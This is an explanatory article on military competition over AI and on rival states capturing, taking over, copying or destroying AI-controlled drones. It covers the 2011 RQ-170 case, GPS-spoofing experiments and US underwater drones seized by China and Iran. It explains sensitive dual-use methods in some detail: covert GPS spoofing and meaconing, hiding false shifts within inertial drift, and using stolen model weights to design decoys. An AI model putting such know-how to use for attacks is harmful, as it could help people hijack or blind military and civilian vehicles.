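# Military competition over advanced AI and the seizure of AI-controlled assets by rival states

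## What can be seized, and why a rival would want it

Military competition over advanced AI is the effort of rival states, above all the United States, China and Russia, to build artificial intelligence into their armed forces faster and better than the others. Most of the effort goes into research, purchasing and training, but some goes into taking, copying or wrecking what the other side has built. Iran captured an American stealth drone in 2011 and an autonomous American underwater drone in September 2026. According to Horowitz and Kahn in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, the first American strikes of the 2026 war against Iran included an attack drone that engineers had copied from an Iranian one.

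Armies have long studied captured weapons, and a captured drone is much like any other, except that a trained AI model may steer it or pick out its targets. A captor may be able to copy that model, test it for weaknesses and retrain it while the original owner goes on using it. An asset is strategic if its loss would shift the balance of power between states, and not only the course of one engagement. Most of the machines that states have captured so far were not strategic in this sense, but they are still the best available evidence on how such seizures work.

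### Models and weights

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It can be written as *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, such as a camera image, *y* is the output, such as "tank, 90 per cent likely", and *w* is all the weights together.

Training is the search for good values of *w*. A computer runs the function on an example, measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this for millions or billions of examples. Running the model is far simpler because the weights stay fixed and the computer only calculates *y* for each new *x*.

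Stealing a model is attractive because building one costs far more than copying it. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, distinguishes older models, which do a single task such as image recognition, from foundation models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which learn general patterns that users can adapt to many purposes, including military ones. Building a usable model takes skilled people, good data and a great deal of computing. The study group judges that the expense, together with export controls on the best chips, puts a national model out of reach for smaller states. The finished weights, however, are just a file. At two bytes per weight, a small detector with ten million weights takes up 20 megabytes, and a model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

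Anyone who has the file and software that can run it can use the model without training it. The file does not contain the training data or any record of what the builders tried and abandoned, and no one can reliably predict from the weights alone what the model will do in a given situation. But the holder can privately run the model on as many inputs as they like and see where it fails. They can find failures faster with the calculation that adjusts weights during training. If they hold *w* fixed, the same calculation shows which small change to *x* raises the error most. An army could use this to search for a paint pattern or decoy that keeps the model from recognizing a tank.

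### From piloted to autonomous

A person steers a remotely piloted machine over a radio link or a cable. Most drones in the Russia-Ukraine war are remotely piloted, including the millions of small first-person-view drones that pilots fly using video from the drone's camera. Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that most of these drones are only as effective as the person flying them.

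A partly autonomous drone takes over some of the pilot's tasks, most commonly terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target and the drone keeps heading for it if the link fails. Other drones can navigate without satellite signals by tracking their own motion or matching camera images to stored ones. These systems can be inexpensive. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. Steckler cites an estimate from the think tank CSIS that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remain imprecise.

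Steckler uses the term "autonomous drones" only for systems that navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without needing human control. The Belfer Center study group similarly defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without real-time human supervision. Military writers often describe the degree of human control in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human *on* the loop, a person watches and can intervene; with the human *out* of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attacks. According to Steckler, all unmanned systems in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot in August 2026, and many needed a crew.

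Autonomy changes what an enemy can get at. A pilot's link is something to jam and occasionally to hijack, and a drone that depends on satellite navigation is open to spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. A drone with an onboard model, one that runs on the machine itself and needs no link to a remote computer, is much less exposed to either. But it carries the model over enemy territory, and when the drone comes down the model comes down with it. (Some units in Ukraine get round jamming with fibre-optic cable instead, which keeps the pilot in charge and requires no model on board at all.)

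A downed drone seldom carries its owner's best AI. Small drones cannot carry much computing or battery power, and Steckler reports that the top object detectors for such hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Reasoning models on drones take far too long to reach a decision in battle. The strongest models therefore stay on servers, well away from the front.

### Where the value sits

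An AI-controlled asset is a machine or facility whose military value depends on a trained model, wherever that model runs. Few such assets are strategic, and price helps identify them. Horowitz and Kahn place drones on a scale from attritable, meaning cheap enough that the owner plans to lose some, to exquisite, meaning expensive and hard to replace. Iran's Shahed-136, a long-range drone that destroys itself on its target, costs between $20,000 and $50,000. Large surveillance drones that fly for a day at a time can cost millions. Ukraine sends out about 9,000 drones a day, so losing even a hundred of them makes little strategic difference.

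However, a drone's price can understate its value to an enemy. If every drone in a fleet carries the same model, the cheapest one gives the enemy as good a copy as the most expensive. An owner who can accept losing the airframe may therefore still need to protect the model.

Most of the value of a stealth aircraft or a quiet submarine is in its shape, coatings and sensors. In a $500 quadcopter with a good recognition model, the model may be the only part a rival does not already know how to make. Data is also valuable because so little of it exists. The robotaxi company Waymo has a dataset of over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but Steckler found nothing comparable for military machines in unfamiliar terrain. The manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme to supply trustworthy AI, admitted in 2024 that the army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered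 and unlabelled. This scarcity gives a rival reason to want the recordings on a captured machine, and it means that a thief who has the model's weights but no similar data will struggle to improve them.

The servers are the most plausible strategic assets that exist today. The Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir, runs mainly on computer vision and has recently added large language models. According to an official of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, computer vision raised the number of targets that operators could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. No single drone contributes nearly as much. But a model can matter a great deal to one part of a war without changing the balance of power. Steckler is unimpressed by Maven's result, and the strike figures support that view. US forces struck more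 than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, which is a small fraction of what Maven could supposedly process, and the bombardment did not bring strategic success.

People and methods are the hardest thing to seize and perhaps the most important. Steckler builds on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that states gain military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, not merely by inventing it. If Ding is right, stealing an invention gives a rival only part of the advantage. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative fits his argument. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 and promised several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them a flying munition that costs roughly $100,000 apiece. The United States owned the designs but was held back by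 purchasing rules, split responsibilities and a shortage of factories. A rival that stole the same designs would have to solve each of these problems for itself.

### Four ways to lose it

Capture means taking physical possession of a machine. It deprives the owner of one unit and lets the captor's engineers open the machine at leisure, measure its parts, look for faults and perhaps read out the AI model. The engineers also learn which of many possible designs worked, which can save years of trial and error. The captor is least certain to benefit from using the machine, because a single foreign machine needs keys, spare parts and ground equipment that the captor usually lacks.

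Takeover means gaining command of a machine, or steering it, without first possessing it. The rival mainly wants to use the machine, and can turn it around or land it. If the rival lands it, takeover ends in capture. The stakes depend on how many machines one control system runs. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports a Chinese military request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. An intruder in a system like that could misdirect a whole formation.

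A thief can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers to reproduce its abilities. Either method gives the thief a usable model and speeds up its own development. Stolen weights also give the thief an ideal way to look for the model's weaknesses. The owner still has the model but no longer has exclusive possession of it, and may not notice the theft.

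Destroying an asset only denies it to the opponent, but for some purposes that is enough. Chinese doctrine includes what Probasco and colleagues translate as "system destruction warfare", which aims to paralyse an opponent by striking critical nodes such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. Steckler mentions reports that China also trains soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", with techniques to corrupt enemy data, exploit weaknesses in algorithms and strike data infrastructure. Corrupted data can ruin a model without damaging the machines that run it.

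A stolen model and a stolen tank part company mainly in what happens after the theft.

| | Stolen tank | Stolen AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner still have it? | No | Yes |
| How many does the thief gain? | One | As many copies as the thief has computers to run |
| Can the thief change it? | Yes, by refitting that one vehicle | Yes, by retraining it once and copying the result |
| What does one loss expose? | The armour, gun and electronics of that type | The behaviour of every machine that runs the same model |
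| What can the owner do? | Recapture or destroy it | Replace the model in the rest of the fleet; the thief's copies remain |

Retraining is the only entry in the table with no real parallel among older weapons. A thief can continue training the stolen weights on new examples, so that a model that recognizes one army's vehicles learns to recognize another's, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. The owner can retrain too, and every update makes the thief's knowledge of the old version less useful, though it is uncertain by how much, because a decoy that fools one model often fools closely related ones.

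Whether seizing any of this is worth a quarrel with another state depends on what AI does for an army. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. These competitions help explain why rivals want different things. A cheap drone design serves a state that wants quantity. A state that is hiding its forces can learn from a captured recognition model what the other side can find. A frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, can help with cyber operations and command. In its annual report to Congress on China's military, summarized in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon says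 that language models can help with code for cyber operations and with questions that arise in military decisions.

### The competition in late 2026

American plans for military AI are large and very recent. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has an AI Acceleration Strategy whose projects include AI-powered swarms, software agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. In September General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that American formations must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

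Two weeks later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes Project Agincourt, the interim team that is to prepare the command. The team's two leaders set out the timetable in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but the two leaders wrote that the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not act.

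The forces themselves are further behind. Steckler concluded in August 2026 that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Steckler expects that a war against an equal opponent would remove most of the obstacles, but that some technical and industrial ones would remain, and the war might not last long enough for the change to matter. What a rival could capture from American forces today is therefore a poor guide to what it might capture after a few years of mobilization.

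China's leaders describe "intelligentization", the military use of AI and other emerging technologies, as the third stage of a long modernization that began with machinery and then networks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and the gradual creation of an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft had already featured prominently in the September 2025 military parade, The Decoder reported. The Diplomat's *Machines in the Alleyways* covers research linked to the Chinese military on lethal autonomous swarms for urban combat, with Taiwan as the likely setting.

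Parades and research papers prove little about what works. Probasco and colleagues had better evidence, more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many are for systems that support commanders' decisions, which the Chinese military values partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Others are for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments, and none concerns a major weapons system. The collection leaves out classified documents, and the analysis mostly excludes autonomous vehicles, so it gives a fuller picture of China's interest in data tools than of its drones. On that evidence, the Chinese and American militaries look rather alike. Probasco and colleagues also found signs that the Chinese military wants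 advanced American-designed chips and uses Chinese language models that developers trained on American ones.

Russia has a smaller AI industry than either but far more recent combat experience. Like Ukraine, it makes millions of unmanned systems a year, and Horowitz and Kahn report that in 2026 it aimed to build up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones (its version of the Shahed) a day. Pilots still fly most of its smaller drones, though some newer types carry AI guidance. Some of the computers for that guidance come from the United States. Investigators have documented Nvidia's Jetson processors, which are small and can run an AI model on board, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. Russia buys them on the grey market.

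## Iran's capture of a US stealth drone in 2011: can a machine be taken over from outside?

The best-known claim that one state took over another's aircraft in flight concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force flew for the CIA. In early December 2011, one of these drones disappeared near the Afghan-Iranian border, and a few days later Iranian state television showed it almost intact. Iran said its specialists had misled the drone's navigation and made it land. American officials said it had malfunctioned.

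The RQ-170 had a remote crew and an autopilot, and nothing published suggests that it carried a trained AI model. It was also not a strategic asset. Lockheed Martin built only 20 to 30 of them, but the Air Force kept flying the type after the loss, and *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award* (Trevithick, 2026) mentions two units known to operate it. The case is still instructive because a drone steered by an AI model also has to calculate its position. An outsider who can corrupt that calculation may be able to redirect the drone without touching its software.

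### What happened to the RQ-170

The drone came down near Kashmar, a city in north-eastern Iran about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. American officials first said they had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, and soon acknowledged that it was the CIA's. The aircraft shown on Iranian television had a dent in its left wing, and anti-American banners hid its underside and landing gear. Some American officials maintained that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it and painted over the damage.

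President Obama confirmed the loss on 12 December. KKrVA's *Who Copied Who*, an essay from the Swedish academy of war sciences, quotes him as saying, "We've asked for it back." Iran had already complained to the UN Security Council about the violation of its airspace, and it never returned the drone. Former vice president Dick Cheney said that Obama should have ordered an air strike to destroy the aircraft as soon as it went down. That would have kept the technology from Iran, but it would have meant bombing Iranian soil.

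The fullest Iranian account appeared in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The unnamed engineer, who was reportedly working on the captured aircraft, said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then sent it false GPS signals, so the autopilot calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan and landed. They did not need to break into the control link. The landing site and the base had almost the same altitude, but a difference of a few metres damaged the drone's belly, and the banners were there to hide the damage.

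A senior American official told Fox News that this claim was "ludicrous". But the Americans had trouble explaining how a pilotless jet could come down from high altitude in one piece, which one senior military official called a major question. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, later said only that the aircraft had a problem and landed where it was not supposed to. Both sides agree that Iran had the drone and that it was largely intact, but they disagree about why it landed.

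### How false signals shift a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a coded signal from which a receiver can tell when the signal left and where the satellite was. The signal travels at the speed of light, *c*, so its delay gives the distance. But the receiver measures the delay with a cheap clock, and an error of one millionth of a second adds 300 metres to every distance. It therefore has to solve for the clock error as well. For each satellite *i*, the measured distance is

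*ρᵢ* = |*sᵢ* − *x*| + *c·b*

where *sᵢ* is the satellite's position, *x* is the receiver's position and *b* is the clock error. There are four unknowns, three coordinates and *b*, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

With five or more satellites, the receiver has more equations than unknowns, so it can check the equations against each other. If one signal is wrong, no single position fits all the distances, and the receiver can raise an alarm. Psiaki and Humphreys's *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* describes this check as a rudimentary defence against spoofing, because it catches only signals that disagree. An attacker can choose a false position *x′* and a false clock error *b′*, calculate the distance that a receiver there would measure to each satellite, and transmit signals with the matching delays. The equations then fit *x′* perfectly, so the receiver raises no alarm.

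The attacker also has to get the receiver to follow the false signals instead of the real ones. The crude method is to jam the receiver until it loses the satellites, then offer stronger false signals when it searches for them again. In the subtler method, the attacker starts with false signals that match the real ones at the target's antenna but are too weak to notice. The attacker slowly raises their power until the receiver is tracking them, then shifts their delays a little at a time so that the receiver never loses its lock. Real satellite signals are so faint by the time they reach the ground that a low-power transmitter can drown them out.

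False position signals can change a drone's course because its autopilot corrects for apparent errors. If the signals make the drone appear to be drifting north of its route, the autopilot flies it south.

### The Texas experiments

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test of this on a real aircraft six months after the Iranian incident. The US Department of Homeland Security invited the University of Texas team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where they attacked the university's own Hornet Mini. This is a helicopter drone about five feet long, of the sort police forces use. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, and the team's transmitter was on a hilltop 620 metres away.

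The false signals took over the drone's GPS receiver at once, and in the last three runs the operator used them to make the drone drop sharply. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height between altimeter readings. When the false signals showed the drone climbing, the estimated height rose and the autopilot flew downwards to compensate. The attacker could not reach the altimeter, but it failed to protect the drone because the software combined its readings with GPS data that the attacker controlled.

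Shepard and colleagues claimed only short-term control. An autopilot keeps an aircraft steady by constantly measuring and correcting its error. Spoofing breaks that feedback loop, so the attacker has to keep the aircraft steady instead. This requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how the autopilot will respond. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control. The team concluded that an attacker can easily crash a drone by spoofing but would find it hard to fly one precisely.

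In June 2013 the team moved to a larger and slower target. UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes how two graduate students stood on the upper deck of the White Rose of Drachs, a 213-foot yacht sailing about 30 miles off Italy, and aimed a device the size of a briefcase at its two GPS antennas. The false signals gradually overpowered the real ones, and the team steered the yacht off course. A ship gives an attacker more time than a helicopter does, and it has a ready excuse for being pushed sideways. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, showed that an attacker can disguise the deception as the effect of slowly changing ocean currents. (The yacht's crew had invited the attackers aboard, which is more help than an enemy would normally get.)

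In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) worked out the theory of capturing a drone with false GPS signals. They count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate the position and velocity that the drone calculates for itself, even if no one has physically seized it. They analysed both open attacks and covert ones, in which the attacker also tries to keep the drone's other sensors from revealing the false signals. In simulation, a captured drone could end up far from its flight plan without raising an alarm. In a field test, the team gained rudimentary control of a small helicopter drone, but its navigation errors then grew until it crashed.

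Taking control of a drone still looks difficult in later work. The 2022 paper *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes a system that let an operator alter false signals live with a keyboard or joystick. In closed-chamber tests, popular DJI and Autel drones were still vulnerable to spoofing, but complete control required careful manipulation. Meanwhile, the equipment has become cheap. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues thought that more than 100 university researchers could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch, given a year. A few years later, Psiaki and Humphreys put the price of a simpler one made from ready-made parts at under $5,000.

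### Why the tests do not prove Iran's account

The Texas team attacked civil GPS, whose codes are public. An RQ-170 should have been using the military signals, whose codes nobody can predict without a secret key. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" for this reason. They also noted some experts' suggestion that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil signals when it lost the military ones, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civil ones. The Iranian engineer went further, claiming that getting past the protected GPS was no harder than the hack of Google security certificates earlier that year. Nobody has published evidence for either version.

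An attacker can record encrypted military signals and rebroadcast them at higher power without decrypting them, a technique called meaconing. But Psiaki and Humphreys explain that if the attacker records with a single antenna, the victim's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna. To make a drone over Iran calculate that it was at an Afghan airfield, Iran would have needed an antenna at or near the airfield and a fast relay to Iran. Otherwise, it would have needed a much more elaborate system that records each satellite's signal separately and adjusts each delay individually.

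The drone's inertial navigation is a bigger obstacle to the Iranian account. An inertial system measures acceleration and rotation to track the aircraft's position from a known starting point, so it has no outside signal to forge. American aeronautical engineers objected that such a system, not GPS, was the RQ-170's primary navigation sensor. Inertial systems drift, but a good one on an aircraft drifts by only about two kilometres an hour. If the drone's home base was Kandahar, where it had operated, the false GPS position would have been wrong by about 800 kilometres, the distance from Kandahar to Kashmar. Hiding an error that large inside ordinary drift would take some 400 hours. The Iranian account therefore requires an autopilot that followed GPS even when the inertial system clearly disagreed. A designer could have made that mistake, but it is a lot to assume.

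Iran also had to find the drone. The Texas team knew where its target was, whereas the RQ-170 was shaped to evade radar. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, told Iran Times that detecting it would be "almost like science fiction", although jamming it afterwards would be comparatively easy. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) argued that the engineer's story did not fully explain the capture. Drones that lose their link often fly to a preset point and circle until the link returns. False GPS signals could make the drone circle over Iran instead, but something would still have to make it land.

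Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", even with military-grade GPS. The intact airframe also fits a controlled landing better than a fall, but it does not show who controlled the landing. A fault, or jamming followed by a fault, could have brought the drone down on its belly with much the same damage. Psiaki and Humphreys treated the case as a rumour and knew of no confirmed malicious attack with a coordinated spoofer like the one from Texas. Iran's account remains possible but unproven, and its claims about jamming are easier to believe than its claim of a precise landing.

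### Other ways in

Spoofing is only one route to takeover, and the routes give an attacker very different amounts of control.

| Route | What the attacker controls | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| False navigation signals | The position and speed that the autopilot calculates, and so, roughly, the flight path | While the transmitter is in range and the attacker can track the machine |
| Jamming that triggers a lost-link routine | When the routine starts, but not what it contains | Until the machine regains its link or finishes the routine |
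| Intrusion into the command link or ground station | Potentially everything that the pilot controls | Until the owner notices and shuts the intruder out |
| Inputs crafted to mislead an AI's perception | What the model recognizes or overlooks | While the object is in view, and only until the owner fixes the model |

Jamming is the easiest of these. The attacker drowns out the control link with noise, and the drone follows a routine its designers programmed for losing the link, such as climbing, circling or flying home. The routine is fixed, so an attacker who has studied it can predict where the drone will go next. The Iranian engineer said that his colleagues had learned from less sophisticated American drones that Iran had captured or shot down in earlier years. If so, capturing one drone can make the next easier to capture, even if the captor never manages to copy the first.

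Intrusion offers the most control, but an intruder usually needs the owner's keys or access to the owner's computers. Partial intrusions are well documented. In 2009 American forces found that militants in Iraq had downloaded unencrypted live video from Predator drones with cheap, off-the-shelf software. The militants could watch the video but could not send the drones commands. In October 2011, two months before the loss of the RQ-170, news broke that a keystroke-logging virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a centre for American drone operations. No public evidence links the virus to the loss. An article in Technology and Society lists malicious software and weaknesses in embedded electronics among the threats to drones, along with wireless hacking, jamming and spoofing. Some of these can also affect the ground station.

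Misleading the AI itself is the only route that requires the target to run a trained model. The attacker changes what is in front of the camera, for example with a deceptive paint pattern or by altering landmarks a drone navigates by. This needs no radio, so encryption and radio silence don't stop it. But it is a weak way to steer a drone. The attacker has to place the object in the camera's view, the trick may fail from another angle or in different light, and the model's mistake may not be the one the attacker wanted. The method is better for hiding a tank than for landing a drone, though stealing the model's weights would make it more reliable.

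### How well the defences hold

Encrypted signals are the strongest defence against forgery. Psiaki and Humphreys judged a properly secured military receiver invulnerable to the Texas spoofer. They knew of no civilian receiver on the market that could withstand a state-of-the-art attack. But encryption does not protect against jamming, which blocks the signal instead of imitating it. Meaconing can also get past encryption, within the limits described above.

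Comparing GPS with inertial readings catches sudden jumps in position, but how well it catches slow shifts depends on the quality of the inertial sensors. If an accelerometer has a constant error *a*, the error in position after time *t* is about ½*at*². An accelerometer error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared produces a position error of 180 metres in ten minutes. A cheaper sensor with ten times the error would be off by 1.8 kilometres, and an attacker could hide a false GPS shift of that size within the sensor's error. The defence therefore works better on expensive aircraft than on the small drones that armies now use in the greatest numbers. A receiver can also check for a suspicious rise in signal power, or use several antennas to check that the signals come from different directions in the sky. Psiaki and Humphreys describe ways round many such checks, though these require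 more equipment and more exact knowledge of the target's position.

Visual navigation uses no radio signals that an enemy could jam or spoof. It can fail in fog, darkness or snow, over open water, or where bombardment has changed the landscape.

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far, though mostly of resistance to jamming. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that several times as many drones reach their targets with AI-assisted navigation, which suggests that flying the last stretch without a radio link works well. The estimate does not separate the benefit of resisting jamming from that of relying less on the pilot's skill, and it does not measure resistance to takeover.

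The war with Iran has led to a series of new takeover claims. On 16 November 2026, the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that it had disrupted the controls of an American MQM-170 drone, taken over its flight guidance and landed it intact near the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the Guards counted it as their fourth intact MQM-170 and eighth intact drone in the area. Iran's state broadcaster put the total at ten by 6 December in *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (Press TV, 2026).

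These claims all come from Iran, and even if they are true, they are weak evidence about well-protected aircraft. The MQM-170 is a cheap practice target for air defence crews. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that American forces could use it to provoke Iranian air defences into revealing themselves, which is a job for an expendable drone. Its manufacturer has little reason to fit costly protection to a drone that is meant to be shot down. Iran's electronic warfare seems to have done worse against better aircraft. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) found two videos in which American drones helped to destroy what appeared to be Cobra V8 systems, which Iran uses to jam radars and hamper drones. But two videos are a small sample, and armies rarely publish footage of their failures.

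### The Iranian copies

Iran was able to study the RQ-170 regardless of what brought it down. One American analyst told Defense News at the time that the loss was "like dropping a Ferrari into an ox-cart technology culture". In February 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's camera, including footage from Kandahar. If the video is genuine, the drone's safeguards in case of loss did not erase all the data on board.

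In May 2014 Iran displayed a full-size copy, the Shahed 171 Simorgh, next to the original. The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?* cited sources familiar with the RQ-170 who said that a 60 per cent scale version shown on Iranian television was probably a fake. When Iran broadcast what it called a test flight that November, a Pentagon spokesman said, "There is no way it matches American technology," and RFE/RL's *Pentagon Says Iranian Drone Does Not Match U.S. Technology* reported that the US military considered the drone an inferior copy.

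An Israeli helicopter shot down one of the copies over Israel in February 2018, which made it harder to dismiss them as mock-ups. Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli Air Force told Defense News (2018) and other reporters that the Iranians had "more or less duplicated" the American drone, but declined to say how good the copy was. Bar identified it as a Shahed 171. Tal Inbar, an Israeli analyst, was less sure. The video showed no hot jet exhaust, so he thought the drone might have been the propeller-driven version. Israel said it had tracked the drone from take-off in Syria, through Jordan and into Israeli airspace, and Inbar concluded that Iran needed to improve the drone's stealth.

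Iran went on to build a family of aircraft based on the captured drone. The Aviationist's *Iran's RQ-170 Clone Destroyed in US Strikes* (2026) cites an Iranian defence analyst who lists the full-size Shahed 171, the Shahed 191 Saeqeh at 60 per cent scale, the Shahed 161 at 40 per cent, and two smaller versions with piston engines. The original was unarmed, but in 2016 Iran presented the Saeqeh as an attack drone that could carry four guided bombs. Janes' *IDF details Iranian UAV incursions* (2022) adds the Shahed-197, a type unknown until Israel identified two that it had intercepted in March 2021. In April 2026 the US military released a video of a strike on what looked like one of the copies on the ground, though The Aviationist noted that the targets could have been decoys.

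The evidence suggests that Iran only partly succeeded in copying the RQ-170. It reproduced the shape, got versions of it to fly and adapted them to carry weapons. Outside analysts have found no sign that the copies match the original's stealth, and the quality of their sensors is not publicly known. Shape is the easiest thing to copy from a captured aircraft, since anyone with the airframe can measure it, while materials, engines and electronics are harder to reproduce. The RQ-170's influence on Iran's other drones is even more doubtful. KKrVA points out that the Shahed-136, which Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, is a separate and much cheaper design. It treats the idea that Iran applied lessons from the RQ-170's flight controls to the rest of its fleet as an inference.

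## Two US underwater drones taken by rivals: China in 2016 and Iran in 2026

A drone floating on the surface can be captured without forging a satellite signal. In December 2016, Chinese sailors in a small boat took an American ocean glider from the South China Sea. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards recovered a much larger American underwater drone, a Dive-LD made by Anduril, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The United States admitted both losses, so the arguments since have been about what the captors were entitled to take and how much they gained.

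| | China, December 2016 | Iran, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ocean glider without a propeller | Anduril Dive-LD, 5.8 metres long |
| Reported price | About $150,000 | About $2.5 million |
| Relations with the United States | Peace | War |
| Captor's explanation | It had removed a possible hazard to shipping | It had trapped an enemy submarine |
| Outcome | China returned it after five days | Iran said it would reverse-engineer it |

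Neither machine was a strategic asset, and only the Dive-LD comes close to being an AI-controlled one. A glider follows a simple programmed routine. The Dive-LD has to steer itself because radio barely penetrates seawater, but it is unclear from public descriptions how much of its software is a trained model. The two cases are useful mainly for studying law and politics, because diplomats wrote the law of the sea for crewed ships and there are few examples of how states behave when a ship has no crew.

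### The glider off Subic Bay

USNS Bowditch is a US Navy oceanographic survey ship with a largely civilian crew. On 15 December 2016 it was retrieving two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines, with a Chinese navy rescue ship nearby. The Chinese ship came within about 500 yards and launched a boat, and its sailors took one of the gliders. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for it back. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew acknowledged the call, replied that they were returning to normal operations, and left.

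An ocean glider uses a pump to make itself slightly heavier or lighter than the surrounding water, and its wings turn the slow fall or rise into forward motion. This takes so little power that a glider can stay at sea for weeks, surfacing occasionally to send its readings by satellite. The glider that China took measured temperature, salinity and the speed of sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, and in mild water each extra degree Celsius adds roughly three metres per second. Sound bends towards the layers where it travels more slowly, so a navy that has mapped those layers can predict where its sonar will detect a submarine and where a submarine could hide.

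China had little to learn from the hardware. The Pentagon described the glider as unclassified, and researchers around the world use commercial gliders of the same kind. The recorded data might have shown where the Americans were taking measurements, which could have helped a Chinese analyst guess where they expected to hunt submarines. Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote on Twitter that the United States should let China keep the glider, but the Chinese navy returned it to the destroyer USS Mustin on 20 December, near where Chinese sailors had taken it. China had held the glider for five days, long enough to copy its data, but there is no public evidence that anyone did so.

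### The Dive-LD in the Strait of Hormuz

The Dive-LD is a torpedo-shaped vehicle 19 feet long and 4 feet across. Naval Technology gives its endurance as ten days and its maximum depth as 6,000 metres, far more than the shallow strait requires. Its jobs include mapping the seabed, looking for mines, gathering intelligence and inspecting cables and pipelines. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, adds anti-submarine warfare and reports a weight of three tons and a 2024 price of about $2.5 million. The hull has roughly one cubic metre for sensors and other payloads, according to Sandboxx.

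Iran took the drone on 8 September 2026, during heavy fighting. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, reported in *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026) that on the same day American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had twice fired ballistic missiles at a US warship.

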